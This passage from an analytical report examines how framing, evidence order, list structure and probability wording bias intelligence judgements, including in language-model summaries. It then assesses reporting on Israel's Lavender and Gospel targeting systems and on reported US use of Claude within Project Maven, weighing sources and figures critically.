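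The sample was small, with 36 people from one agency, and most were special agents, a title that usually means investigators, not analysts. But a larger experiment on another profession had similar results. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) gave similar problems to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Both groups showed framing effects, and the accountants were no more resistant when the problem was about business. Skill with numbers evidently does not prevent the bias, even in a person's own field.

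Some researchers dispute that the two versions mean the same thing, since a reader could take "200 people live" to mean at least 200. Reyna and her co-authors reply that people who read the versions as equivalent still show the effect. However, the certain option mentions only the survivors or only the dead, and DeKay (2024) reports that the effect often disappears when the option mentions both.

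Suppose 60 people live near a depot, and officers must choose between two strike plans. One will certainly kill 20 of the residents. The other has a one-third chance of killing all 60 and a two-thirds chance of killing nobody. More officers will probably choose the first plan if a draft says it will leave 40 residents unharmed than if the draft mentions only the 20 deaths. Giving both numbers would take little effort and should reduce this effect, whether a person or a language model writes the draft.

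### The order of the evidence

Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes experiments with experienced Patriot air-defence officers in a Patriot simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas. The officers received the same information in one of two orders, and the order changed how some of them interpreted it. This happened both to officers working alone and to teams of two.

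The officers' first impression prevailed if they could explain the latest item away; otherwise, the latest item had more influence. In the depot file, an officer who reads the informant's account first may decide that the flour distributor is a front for the militia. If she reads the licence first, she may start by thinking of the site as a warehouse and wonder whether the informant has the wrong building. A summary has to present the two items in some order, and either order affects how she interprets them.

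Whitesmith's *Predicting Serial Position Effects* combined the results of earlier experiments and found no convincing evidence that the order of information affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. This makes laboratory results with students somewhat more useful for intelligence work. The size of the bias probably depended on the amount of information, whether people had to rely on memory and whether they had to answer for their judgement, so an effect measured in a short simulator exercise may be larger or smaller in a headquarters.

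### How a list divides the possibilities

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts an invented case about a man detained in a region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts were told each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, was in each tribe. They were also told which of these characteristics the man had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe and, separately, that he was friendly or hostile.

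The man could belong to only one of four tribes, so the probabilities for the four should have added up to 100%. Among analysts who used whatever approach they liked, those probabilities added up to 154% on average, but the same analysts' probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added up to 98%. People assign more total probability to a possibility when someone splits it into parts, which psychologists call an unpacking effect.

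The same could happen with the depot. If a language model's summary lists rocket motors, small arms, explosives and flour as possibilities, three of the four entries are weapons. An analyst who rates each entry separately may arrive at a higher total for weapons than if the summary had listed only "weapons" and "ordinary trade", even though the evidence is the same.

Selection alone can also change a reader's estimate, and the published figures are enough to calculate by how much. The correct probability that the man was hostile is 54%, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe, as Mandel and his co-authors assumed. He spoke a language that was more common in the hostile tribes, but he had no political affiliation, which was more common in the friendly ones. These two clues cancel out exactly. If a summary left out only his lack of affiliation, a perfectly rational reader who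 did not know about the omission would estimate 78%. If it left out only his language, the estimate would be 28%.

### Structured methods

Intelligence agencies would say that they train analysts to correct for such influences. A 2004 US law made structured analytic techniques mandatory. In one of the best known, Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists possible explanations in columns and evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

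This rule can rank a weakly supported explanation above a strongly supported one. Suppose four items strongly support the explanation that the depot stores weapons and one strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. Another explanation has one item mildly in its favour, one mildly against it and three that are neutral, so it scores −1 and ranks higher. The method was meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory, but it does so by ignoring support altogether.

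Half of the 50 British analysts had just learned the technique and had to use it on the detained man. Mandel and colleagues had assigned them at random, so the comparison is a fair test of what the training added. These were the results:

| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four tribes' probabilities | 177% | 154% |
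| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the technique helped. The last row shows a real benefit, as analysts who used the technique were much better at telling useful clues from useless ones. This could help someone faced with a long summary full of irrelevant detail, but it did not make the analysts' probabilities more accurate.

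Neither group did well. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and gave each tribe its share of the population would have been off by an average of under 10 points. The participants had only 14 months' experience on average, and the task suited a statistician better than an analyst, since it supplied exact percentages and stated that the man's answers were true. More experienced analysts working from a real folder might do better, or at least make different errors.

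The groups' methods also differed less than it seems. Dhami and colleagues (2019) examined the same analysts' written work and found that most of those without the training had drawn up a similar table on their own, and that many of those with it had counted supporting evidence despite the rule. The experiment therefore compares a trained version of the method with something not very different, and provides little evidence about analysts who use no method.

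Other tests of the technique give mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) objected that most experiments use only a few items of evidence, and tried the technique on a more complex task. A later paper by the same team, as Mandel and his co-authors describe it, found that the technique reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) among non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) cite an experiment by Whitesmith in which the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of order.

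Correcting the analysts' answers with arithmetic helped more than training the analysts. If an analyst gives four probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they add up to 120%, and taking 5 points off each brings the total to 100%. Such adjustments cut the British analysts' average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of many analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. The remaining error was about 9 points, roughly what an analyst would have had by repeating the population shares.

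Averaging the analysts' answers would not have helped if they had all read a summary that omitted the man's political affiliation, because the average would have moved towards 78% along with the individual answers. The table of hypotheses has the same weakness, because an analyst cannot add a row for a document she has never seen.

### What "likely" means

US intelligence agencies also try to control the wording itself. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of these terms:

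| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale gives terms a common meaning only for readers who know it, and agencies have not always used the same scale. *Write Right* (2005), a column for staff at the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, confirmed that the agency's reporters had once used "possible" for about 20% and "probable" for about 80%. "Possible" is not among the terms in the directive, and 80% is now the top of the range for "probable". A language model that summarises old and new reports together could therefore give readers the wrong probabilities even if it copied every word correctly.

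Even a correct probability term loses information. If an officer wants at least 70% certainty before approving a strike, "likely" covers probabilities on both sides of her threshold. A summary that changes "about 60%" to "likely" follows the scale but hides that the probability is below her threshold. Changing "likely" to "very likely" is worse because it overstates the probability, and Belem and colleagues found that language models often make this kind of change in medical and scientific text.

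### What disappears with the confidence level

Analysts can also state how much confidence they have in a judgement, usually as high, moderate or low. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, while confidence describes how good the basis for that estimate is, including the quality and number of the sources. The directive does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A person or language model shortening the text may then keep the sentence with the conclusion and cut the one about its basis.

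Suppose two depots are each 70% likely to hold weapons, and the officer approves strikes at 60% or above. The estimate for the first depot comes from many independent images and intercepts, and no single new report would change it much. The estimate for the second depends on one informant, who is equally likely to be reliable or to know nothing. The probability is 90% if he is reliable and 50% if he knows nothing, which averages to 70%.

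With both confidence levels removed, the two depots look identical and the officer approves both strikes. But if someone checks on the second informant first, the probability has a 50% chance of falling below her threshold. With the confidence levels, she would have known that waiting was worthwhile for only one depot.

The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, reported that in practice agencies defined confidence levels differently and analysts tended to default to "moderate". Senior officials' questions showed that they did not understand the levels. The paper also argues that confidence and likelihood are not fully separable, since it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgement.

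If most assessments say "moderate confidence", cutting those two words from a summary removes little information, but cutting the explanation that should follow them removes much more. The directive requires analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty, separate reported facts from assumptions and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. They should also identify signs that would change their judgement. In the depot assessment, the sentences about the single second-hand source, the assumption that the motors are still there, and the licence would provide this explanation. These sentences are also the easiest to cut from a summary, because the conclusion reads well without them.

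### Readers and co-writers of language-model text

None of the analysts in these experiments read text written by a language model. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on people who did. The researchers asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

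GPT-3 is many generations old, and the participants were giving opinions rather than weighing evidence. Still, the result raises a doubt about human editing as a safeguard. An analyst who edits a model's draft assessment may remove its mistakes but also come to accept the draft's view of the depot.

Alessa and colleagues cite later findings that experts accepted a language model's suggestions with little revision, and that altered headlines affected group decisions. Their own tests did not include readers. In Cheng and colleagues' medical experiment, which did include them, the AI analyses helped far more people than they misled. So a change in a summary's tone is not in itself evidence of a worse decision.

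Human drafters also frame information, as Pastorino and Moosavi's news summaries showed. The human-written US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes gave confidence levels without explaining them, and its conclusions turned out to be wrong.

Suppose 40% of officers would approve a strike on the depot after reading the whole file, 52% after reading a staff officer's summary and 55% after reading a language model's. The model's summary raises approvals by 15 percentage points compared with the file, but by only 3 compared with the staff officer's summary, which the officers would otherwise have received. An experiment that compared only the file and the model's summary would make the model look five times as influential as it is in practice.

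Even if a model slants its summaries no more than people do on average, it may push a hundred folders in the same direction. Ten staff officers have different habits, so some of their slants will cancel out across those folders. But a consistent slant is easier to correct. Mandel and his co-authors cite earlier work in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were regularly too cautious, and a statistical adjustment removed much of the error. A headquarters could try a similar adjustment to a model's summaries, as long as it kept the same model.

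## Accounts of Israel's target-generation systems

A system that helps pick thousands of targets can repeat the same bias thousands of times. The fullest public accounts of such systems come from the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages on October 7, 2023. Israeli intelligence officers have described two systems to journalists: Lavender, which scored people by how likely they were to be militants, and the Gospel, which proposed buildings to bomb.

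The two systems show how a list, a cut-off and a quota can shape what a person approves, though neither is a language model. A headquarters that used a language model to rank leads would also need a cut-off, and its officers could face the same pressure to move it.

### How Lavender scored people

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100.

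The developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then looked for similar characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People in a war zone may do all of these things for innocent reasons.

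According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone. One source who had worked with the data team said the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the software learned to treat some civilians' calling patterns as signs of militancy.

Someone must set a threshold to turn scores into a list. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said that the unit ranks the results and then determines the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that staff changed the threshold during the war, and that on days when they ran out of targets they attacked at a lower one because their superiors kept shouting for more. He said the list held 37,000 people at its peak.

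### A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. At that 10% error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the full list.

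Sampling error alone makes that figure rough. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. A bigger problem is that the 90% applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. Suppose a list of 20,000 names was 90% accurate, and a lower cut-off then added 17,000 people, 70% of them militants. The list would contain 7,100 errors (2,000 + 5,100), an error rate of 19%.

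Israel's estimate of Hamas's size is further evidence that something like this may have happened. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300. But Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so even if Lavender had found every one of them, the other 3,300 would have had to belong to Islamic Jihad. Few filters combine nearly perfect recall with 90% precision. It seems more likely that the error rate was higher at the peak, or that the army was using a broader definition of a militant. B. said that the definition did vary, and that the broader versions included police and civil defence workers.

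A low error rate among civilians can still produce thousands of mistakes. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million people who were not militants, it classified about 99.8% of them correctly.

The figure of 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths, since the army may never have attacked many of the people on the list. It also leaves out anyone killed beside a correctly identified militant. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Mistaken identity may therefore account for only a small part of the harm to civilians.

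### Twenty seconds per name

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, dealt with dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, usually by his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A separate check of expected civilian deaths followed.

This check could catch women Lavender had marked by mistake, but not men. If a fifth of the 3,700 errors were women, it would remove 740 names and raise the list's accuracy from 90% to about 92%, but a human would still have approved the other 2,960 errors.

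The list was so long that reviewing it thoroughly at the pace commanders wanted was almost impossible. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre in the early days of the war. At five hours per name, 300 soldiers splitting the list would each have needed about 617 hours, or 77 eight-hour days.

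Some officers defended the short check. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in a war. B. said he trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is serious, because grief and anger also cause mistakes. But the army would have to measure its analysts' error rate in the same way to know which was better, and it has published no such comparison.

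Approved names went into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted staff when a person came home. One officer said he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make such decisions.

### The Gospel and its cut-offs

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. It became widely known through +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), which drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post that it combines the output of many algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior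 officer adds those that pass to a target bank.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day in 2021. A source who worked in the army's targets division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

Each target file listed the number of expected civilian deaths, and a second cut-off applied to that number. The source said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike every target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths. A commander who raised the limit to 15 would make many more targets eligible without opening any of their files.

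Software also helped produce some of these predictions. In one case that a soldier described to the Washington Post, analysts counted the phones connecting to a cell tower and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the system showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. This method can miss people because, as the soldier pointed out, young children have no phones and batteries run out. Suppose 4,000 people normally live in a district and the tower detects 900 phones. The system calculates an occupancy of 22.5% and shows green. But if only 60% of the people still there have a working phone, 1,500 people remain and the true occupancy is 37.5%.

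Senior commanders also received reports that did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so a commander who was sceptical of software could not give its findings extra scrutiny. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew which findings came from an algorithm.

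### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejected the central claims about Lavender in a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack.

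According to the statement, military directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Commanders must also weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The military rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It later told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. The published statement contains no figures.

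Part of the disagreement may reflect a gap between rules and practice, since a directive can require an independent examination while staff under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the head of the AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The military has also been open about producing targets quickly, announcing in November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools to do so. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) pointed out that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to generate targets on a large scale.

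### How far the witnesses support each claim

The Guardian also reported on Lavender, but it used testimony from the same six officers, as an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre confirms. The Washington Post's investigation is better corroboration because it drew on documents and its own interviews with more than a dozen people. Some of them may also have spoken to +972, since most sources are anonymous in both reports.

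| Claim | Officers interviewed by +972 | People interviewed by the Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people | Several, supported by the 2023 lecture | Three |
| The list reached about 37,000 | Four | No figure |
| A sample showed 90% accuracy | Number of witnesses not given | No figure |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One, describing his own work | Three minutes to five hours |
| Staff sometimes checked only that the target was male | Several | One |

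The evidence that the scores existed is therefore strong, but the 20-second figure comes from one man's account of his own work, which may be accurate without being typical. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Another said that staff sometimes skipped the confirmation. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

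The officers also disagree about timing. One told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But the army approved adopting Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another source said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands some weeks after that. If the first officer is right, the army used the lists for mass bombing of junior militants for a much shorter time than the other accounts suggest.

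Anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a witness was in a position to know, but these witnesses have a good reason to withhold their names, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Several described their own part in strikes that killed civilians, which people seldom invent, and B. partly defended the system. Their testimony is good evidence that some staff worked this way, but it doesn't show how many did, because the witnesses weren't chosen to represent the whole force.

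Later investigations have not filled this gap. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but could not document when, where or how widely forces used them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the tools seemed to serve speed more than accuracy, and that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

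### Whether the software increased the bombing

Even complete and accurate testimony would not show what the army would have done without Lavender and the Gospel. The figures that +972 Magazine collected on earlier operations in Gaza allow a rough comparison:

| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
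| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

When the army first used its target-generation system, in 2021, it struck fewer targets per day than in 2012. The large increase came in 2023, when policy also changed. According to the officers, the army began to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for attack at home, whatever his rank, and accepted many more civilian deaths. Several officers described a desire for revenge. Half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, and commanders have little need for a scoring system to find such buildings.

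The software more plausibly affected how long Israel could keep bombing at this rate. Intelligence sources said the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. In 2023 the target bank ran low again, and two people told the Washington Post that the Gospel refilled it and let the campaign continue without a break.

Without the software, the army might have struck less, or it might have struck as often on weaker evidence. The policy of attacking junior militants required a list that no staff could have compiled by hand, and the list made the policy workable. Interviews with people who saw the software and the policy only in combination cannot separate their effects.

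### Language models and intercepted Arabic

Reports about language models in Israeli intelligence appeared mainly in 2025. In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the Israeli military's use of AI from the two companies reached nearly 200 times its pre-October 7 level in March 2024. The company data showed heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models, but did not identify the specific OpenAI models. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought the models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

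An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he used Azure to find conversations in long documents, including passages where people gave each other directions. Staff could then cross-check the results with the military's own targeting systems. An officer also said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. But checking the recording is an extra step, and three people told the Washington Post that Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists as it reorganised around engineers.

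Slang was a particular problem. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the unit's software could not tell the two meanings apart. Passing on every mention would have given analysts too many conversations about fruit to read, but dropping them all would have missed some references to bombs. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic tools failed to understand key slang.

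Human review sometimes caught errors. The Associated Press also reported that a targeting system had treated a list of school pupils as potential militants. The only evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet called "finals", which held at least 1,000 names from an exam list. An officer noticed the mistake because the spreadsheet was still attached to the files. A one-line summary such as "appears on a list of names with other suspects" might have given him no reason to look.

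Unit 8200 was also building a large language model. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. One source said the training data totaled 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. The unit wanted everyday phone calls, including those with no intelligence value, because existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects.

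There is unusually good evidence that this project existed. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as its leader, described it in a public lecture, and a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs confirmed that some of the company's employees had worked on the project as reservists. The sources expected the model to answer analysts' questions about particular people. It was still in training in late 2024, and the sources did not establish whether the army had deployed it.

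Smaller language models were already in use, mainly for the West Bank. Sources told +972 Magazine that these models translated conversations and identified Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Commanders could read the results in Hebrew without relying on the unit's language specialists, and choose people to arrest. One source said, "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month."

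These accounts concern arrests, not air strikes, but the quota resembles the pressure that B. described. The sources worried less about mistranslations than about how many people the tools exposed to arrest. If vague suspicion is enough to detain someone, an accurate model applied to everyone's messages will flag grounds to detain a great many people. The military did not answer detailed questions and said only that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure maximum accuracy.

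Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. That September, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian calls on the company's servers. As of late 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that Unit 8200's own chatbot is in service, no published test of its accuracy, and no account from an officer who approved a strike after reading its answers.

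## Reporting on language models in American targeting

American officials have confirmed that they used AI in a war, and journalists have named Anthropic's Claude as the language model involved. No one has established as much about Unit 8200's chatbot. Much of the detail comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, credits her with hundreds of interviews. Many later articles about Maven also draw on the book, so two articles that agree may well be relying on the same source.

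### From labelled objects to written answers

The Pentagon sent algorithms to Somalia in December 2017 to label objects in drone video. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson explains that the algorithms assessed each frame separately, so a label flickered whenever they missed the object for a moment. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. A contractor later persuaded them to try again, and during a live raid the software spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. But according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong.

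By 2020, the software was proposing targets, at least in training. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a disused tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers were also studying the images, so they could see what the program had passed over.

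Project Maven was already analysing text in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, but newer language models could write reports as well as read them. Vannevar Labs (2025), which sells such tools, quoted a Marine captain whose unit used one in the Pacific. The tool filtered foreign media for every mention of the unit and wrote a summary, which officers presented to commanders about every two weeks. The subject was harmless, but the tool both chose the articles and described them. There were also reports in 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, was issuing machine-generated intelligence products.

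Language models have since become ordinary office software in the US military. Fudan University cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million personnel used its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch. Most of these users presumably have no role in targeting.

### What sources say Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026, reportedly with help from Claude. CSIS relays reports that Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system, while Kraus mentions reports that Maven's software supported the operation. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) mentions reports that Pentagon leaders planned the mission with Claude and other Anthropic tools. None of these accounts includes an example of Claude's output or identifies who read it.

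Accounts of the war in Iran, which began on February 28, are more detailed. Three anonymous people told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to target in real time and prioritize targets, according to The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Decoder, also citing the Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Wall Street Journal attributed more to Claude itself, listing its tasks as intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026).

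Other sources describe a smaller role. In Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that US forces used Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up lists of targets. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use but does not directly recommend targets. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson said that language models were speeding up the steps that allow a quick decision, while computer vision was used to find targets in imagery. A Defense Department official, speaking to MIT Technology Review in March 2026, described ranking a list of targets as a possible use of a language model, not something that forces had done.

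| Task | Claim | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing documents | Maven has language-model tools for this | Unpublished Palantir documents, through CSIS |
| Finding patterns in detections, developing courses of action | Language models can do this | Named former official, through Manson and CSIS |
| Generating "points of interest" | A variety of AI tools helped with this in Iran | Official spokesperson, through Bateman and Manson |
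| Suggesting and ranking targets | Maven did this with Claude embedded in it | Anonymous, second-hand through The Decoder |
| Assessing intelligence, identifying targets, simulating battles | Claude did this | Second-hand, through Olson |
| Ranking a list of targets | A language model might do this | Defense Department official, hypothetical |
| Drafting legal justifications | Maven does this | Second-hand |
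| Drawing up target lists | Claude did not do this | Anonymous, through Channel 4 News |

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the Post's sources were talking about Maven, which also contains computer vision and other software, while the source close to Anthropic was talking about Claude. Maven could have suggested hundreds of targets without Claude choosing any of them. Claude could also have ranked or described the sites on a list that analysts had drawn up, which would still affect how soon they got to the depot.

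The source close to Anthropic also had reasons to play down Claude's role. The company was suing the Pentagon, and news had just broken that outdated data may have led US forces to strike a school. The source may not have known Claude's full role, since Manson told Hendrix that no company can see everything its tools do on classified networks.

Defense One is right that much of Maven is older than any language model and could run without one. But if officers use Maven's other tools through a language model, the model can still affect which results they see and how those results are worded.

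### Targets processed, proposed and struck

The best-known figure for the effect of language models comes from Manson. GZERO Media (2026) reports her finding that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official in her book who said language models made targeting five times faster. Both figures are fivefold increases, so they may be two versions of one claim.

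Neither account defines "process". It could mean that the system stored a location, that an analyst looked at it, or that a full target folder went through vetting. The figure is also a capacity, and no public record shows how many targets Maven actually processed on any day of the war.

Strike counts are better documented. US Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the command's total on March 11 as 5,500, and Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reported an official figure of 11,000 on the war's 32nd day.

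| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the period to March 11 | 4,500 | about 410 |
| March 11 to March 31 | 5,500 | about 275 |

Even on the first day, forces struck no more targets than Maven could reportedly process without language models, and they struck far fewer after that. The strike counts therefore cannot show that language models increased the bombing. Manson told Hendrix that the thousand strikes on the first day were not necessarily due to AI. Planners also had time to prepare targets before the war started.

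The terms for a proposed target are just as vague. A "point of interest" might be a fully checked target or only a location on a map. American officers helping Ukraine find Russian forces in 2022 used the term for the information they passed on, so that the United States would not appear to be fighting Russia. Each point usually included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. According to Kraus, the officers shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Central Command's spokesperson used the same term for what AI tools helped generate in Iran.

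Strikes and targets are also different counts. An Israeli official told the Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in Iran, nearly two per target. Comparing that number of strikes with the American number of targets would give the wrong idea of which country had bombed more sites.

If Maven did process 5,000 targets on a day when forces struck 275, people or software set aside about 95% of them. Suppose ten analysts each spend 12 hours a day checking what the system produces. They would have about seven minutes per target for 1,000 targets, but less than a minute and a half for 5,000. The headquarters can hire more analysts, accept shorter checks or let software discard most of the targets first. The last option brings back the problem of recall, because the software may discard valid targets.

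Companies' claims about speed need the same care. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in March that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for the Iran war. That would mean 1,200 to 2,400 times as many targets per person per month. One person probably did not collect, vet and legally review 2,000 targets in two weeks. Sankar was probably counting a narrower task, and Palantir benefits if the number sounds large.

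### The officer who learned to click "accept"

GZERO Media also relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little indication of why the machine had flagged them. Kraus quotes an officer describing the same rapid agreement with the algorithm's conclusions.

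This is one unnamed officer's experience, retold by others, and seems to concern computer-vision detections. He was accepting potential targets, so other people may have vetted them before any strike. It is unclear whether he was wrong to trust the system. If he had checked hundreds of detections and found nearly all of them correct, accepting the next one quickly would be reasonable. But he would also check less if he had become complacent, as people did in the cockpit experiments when an aid was usually right. To tell the two apart, his unit would have to slip known errors into the queue and count how many he accepted.

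Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 suggests that the human role was shrinking before language models became important. Maven's developers had counted six points in their decision cycle where a person took part, and the software was taking over at three of them. People still made the final decision to strike.

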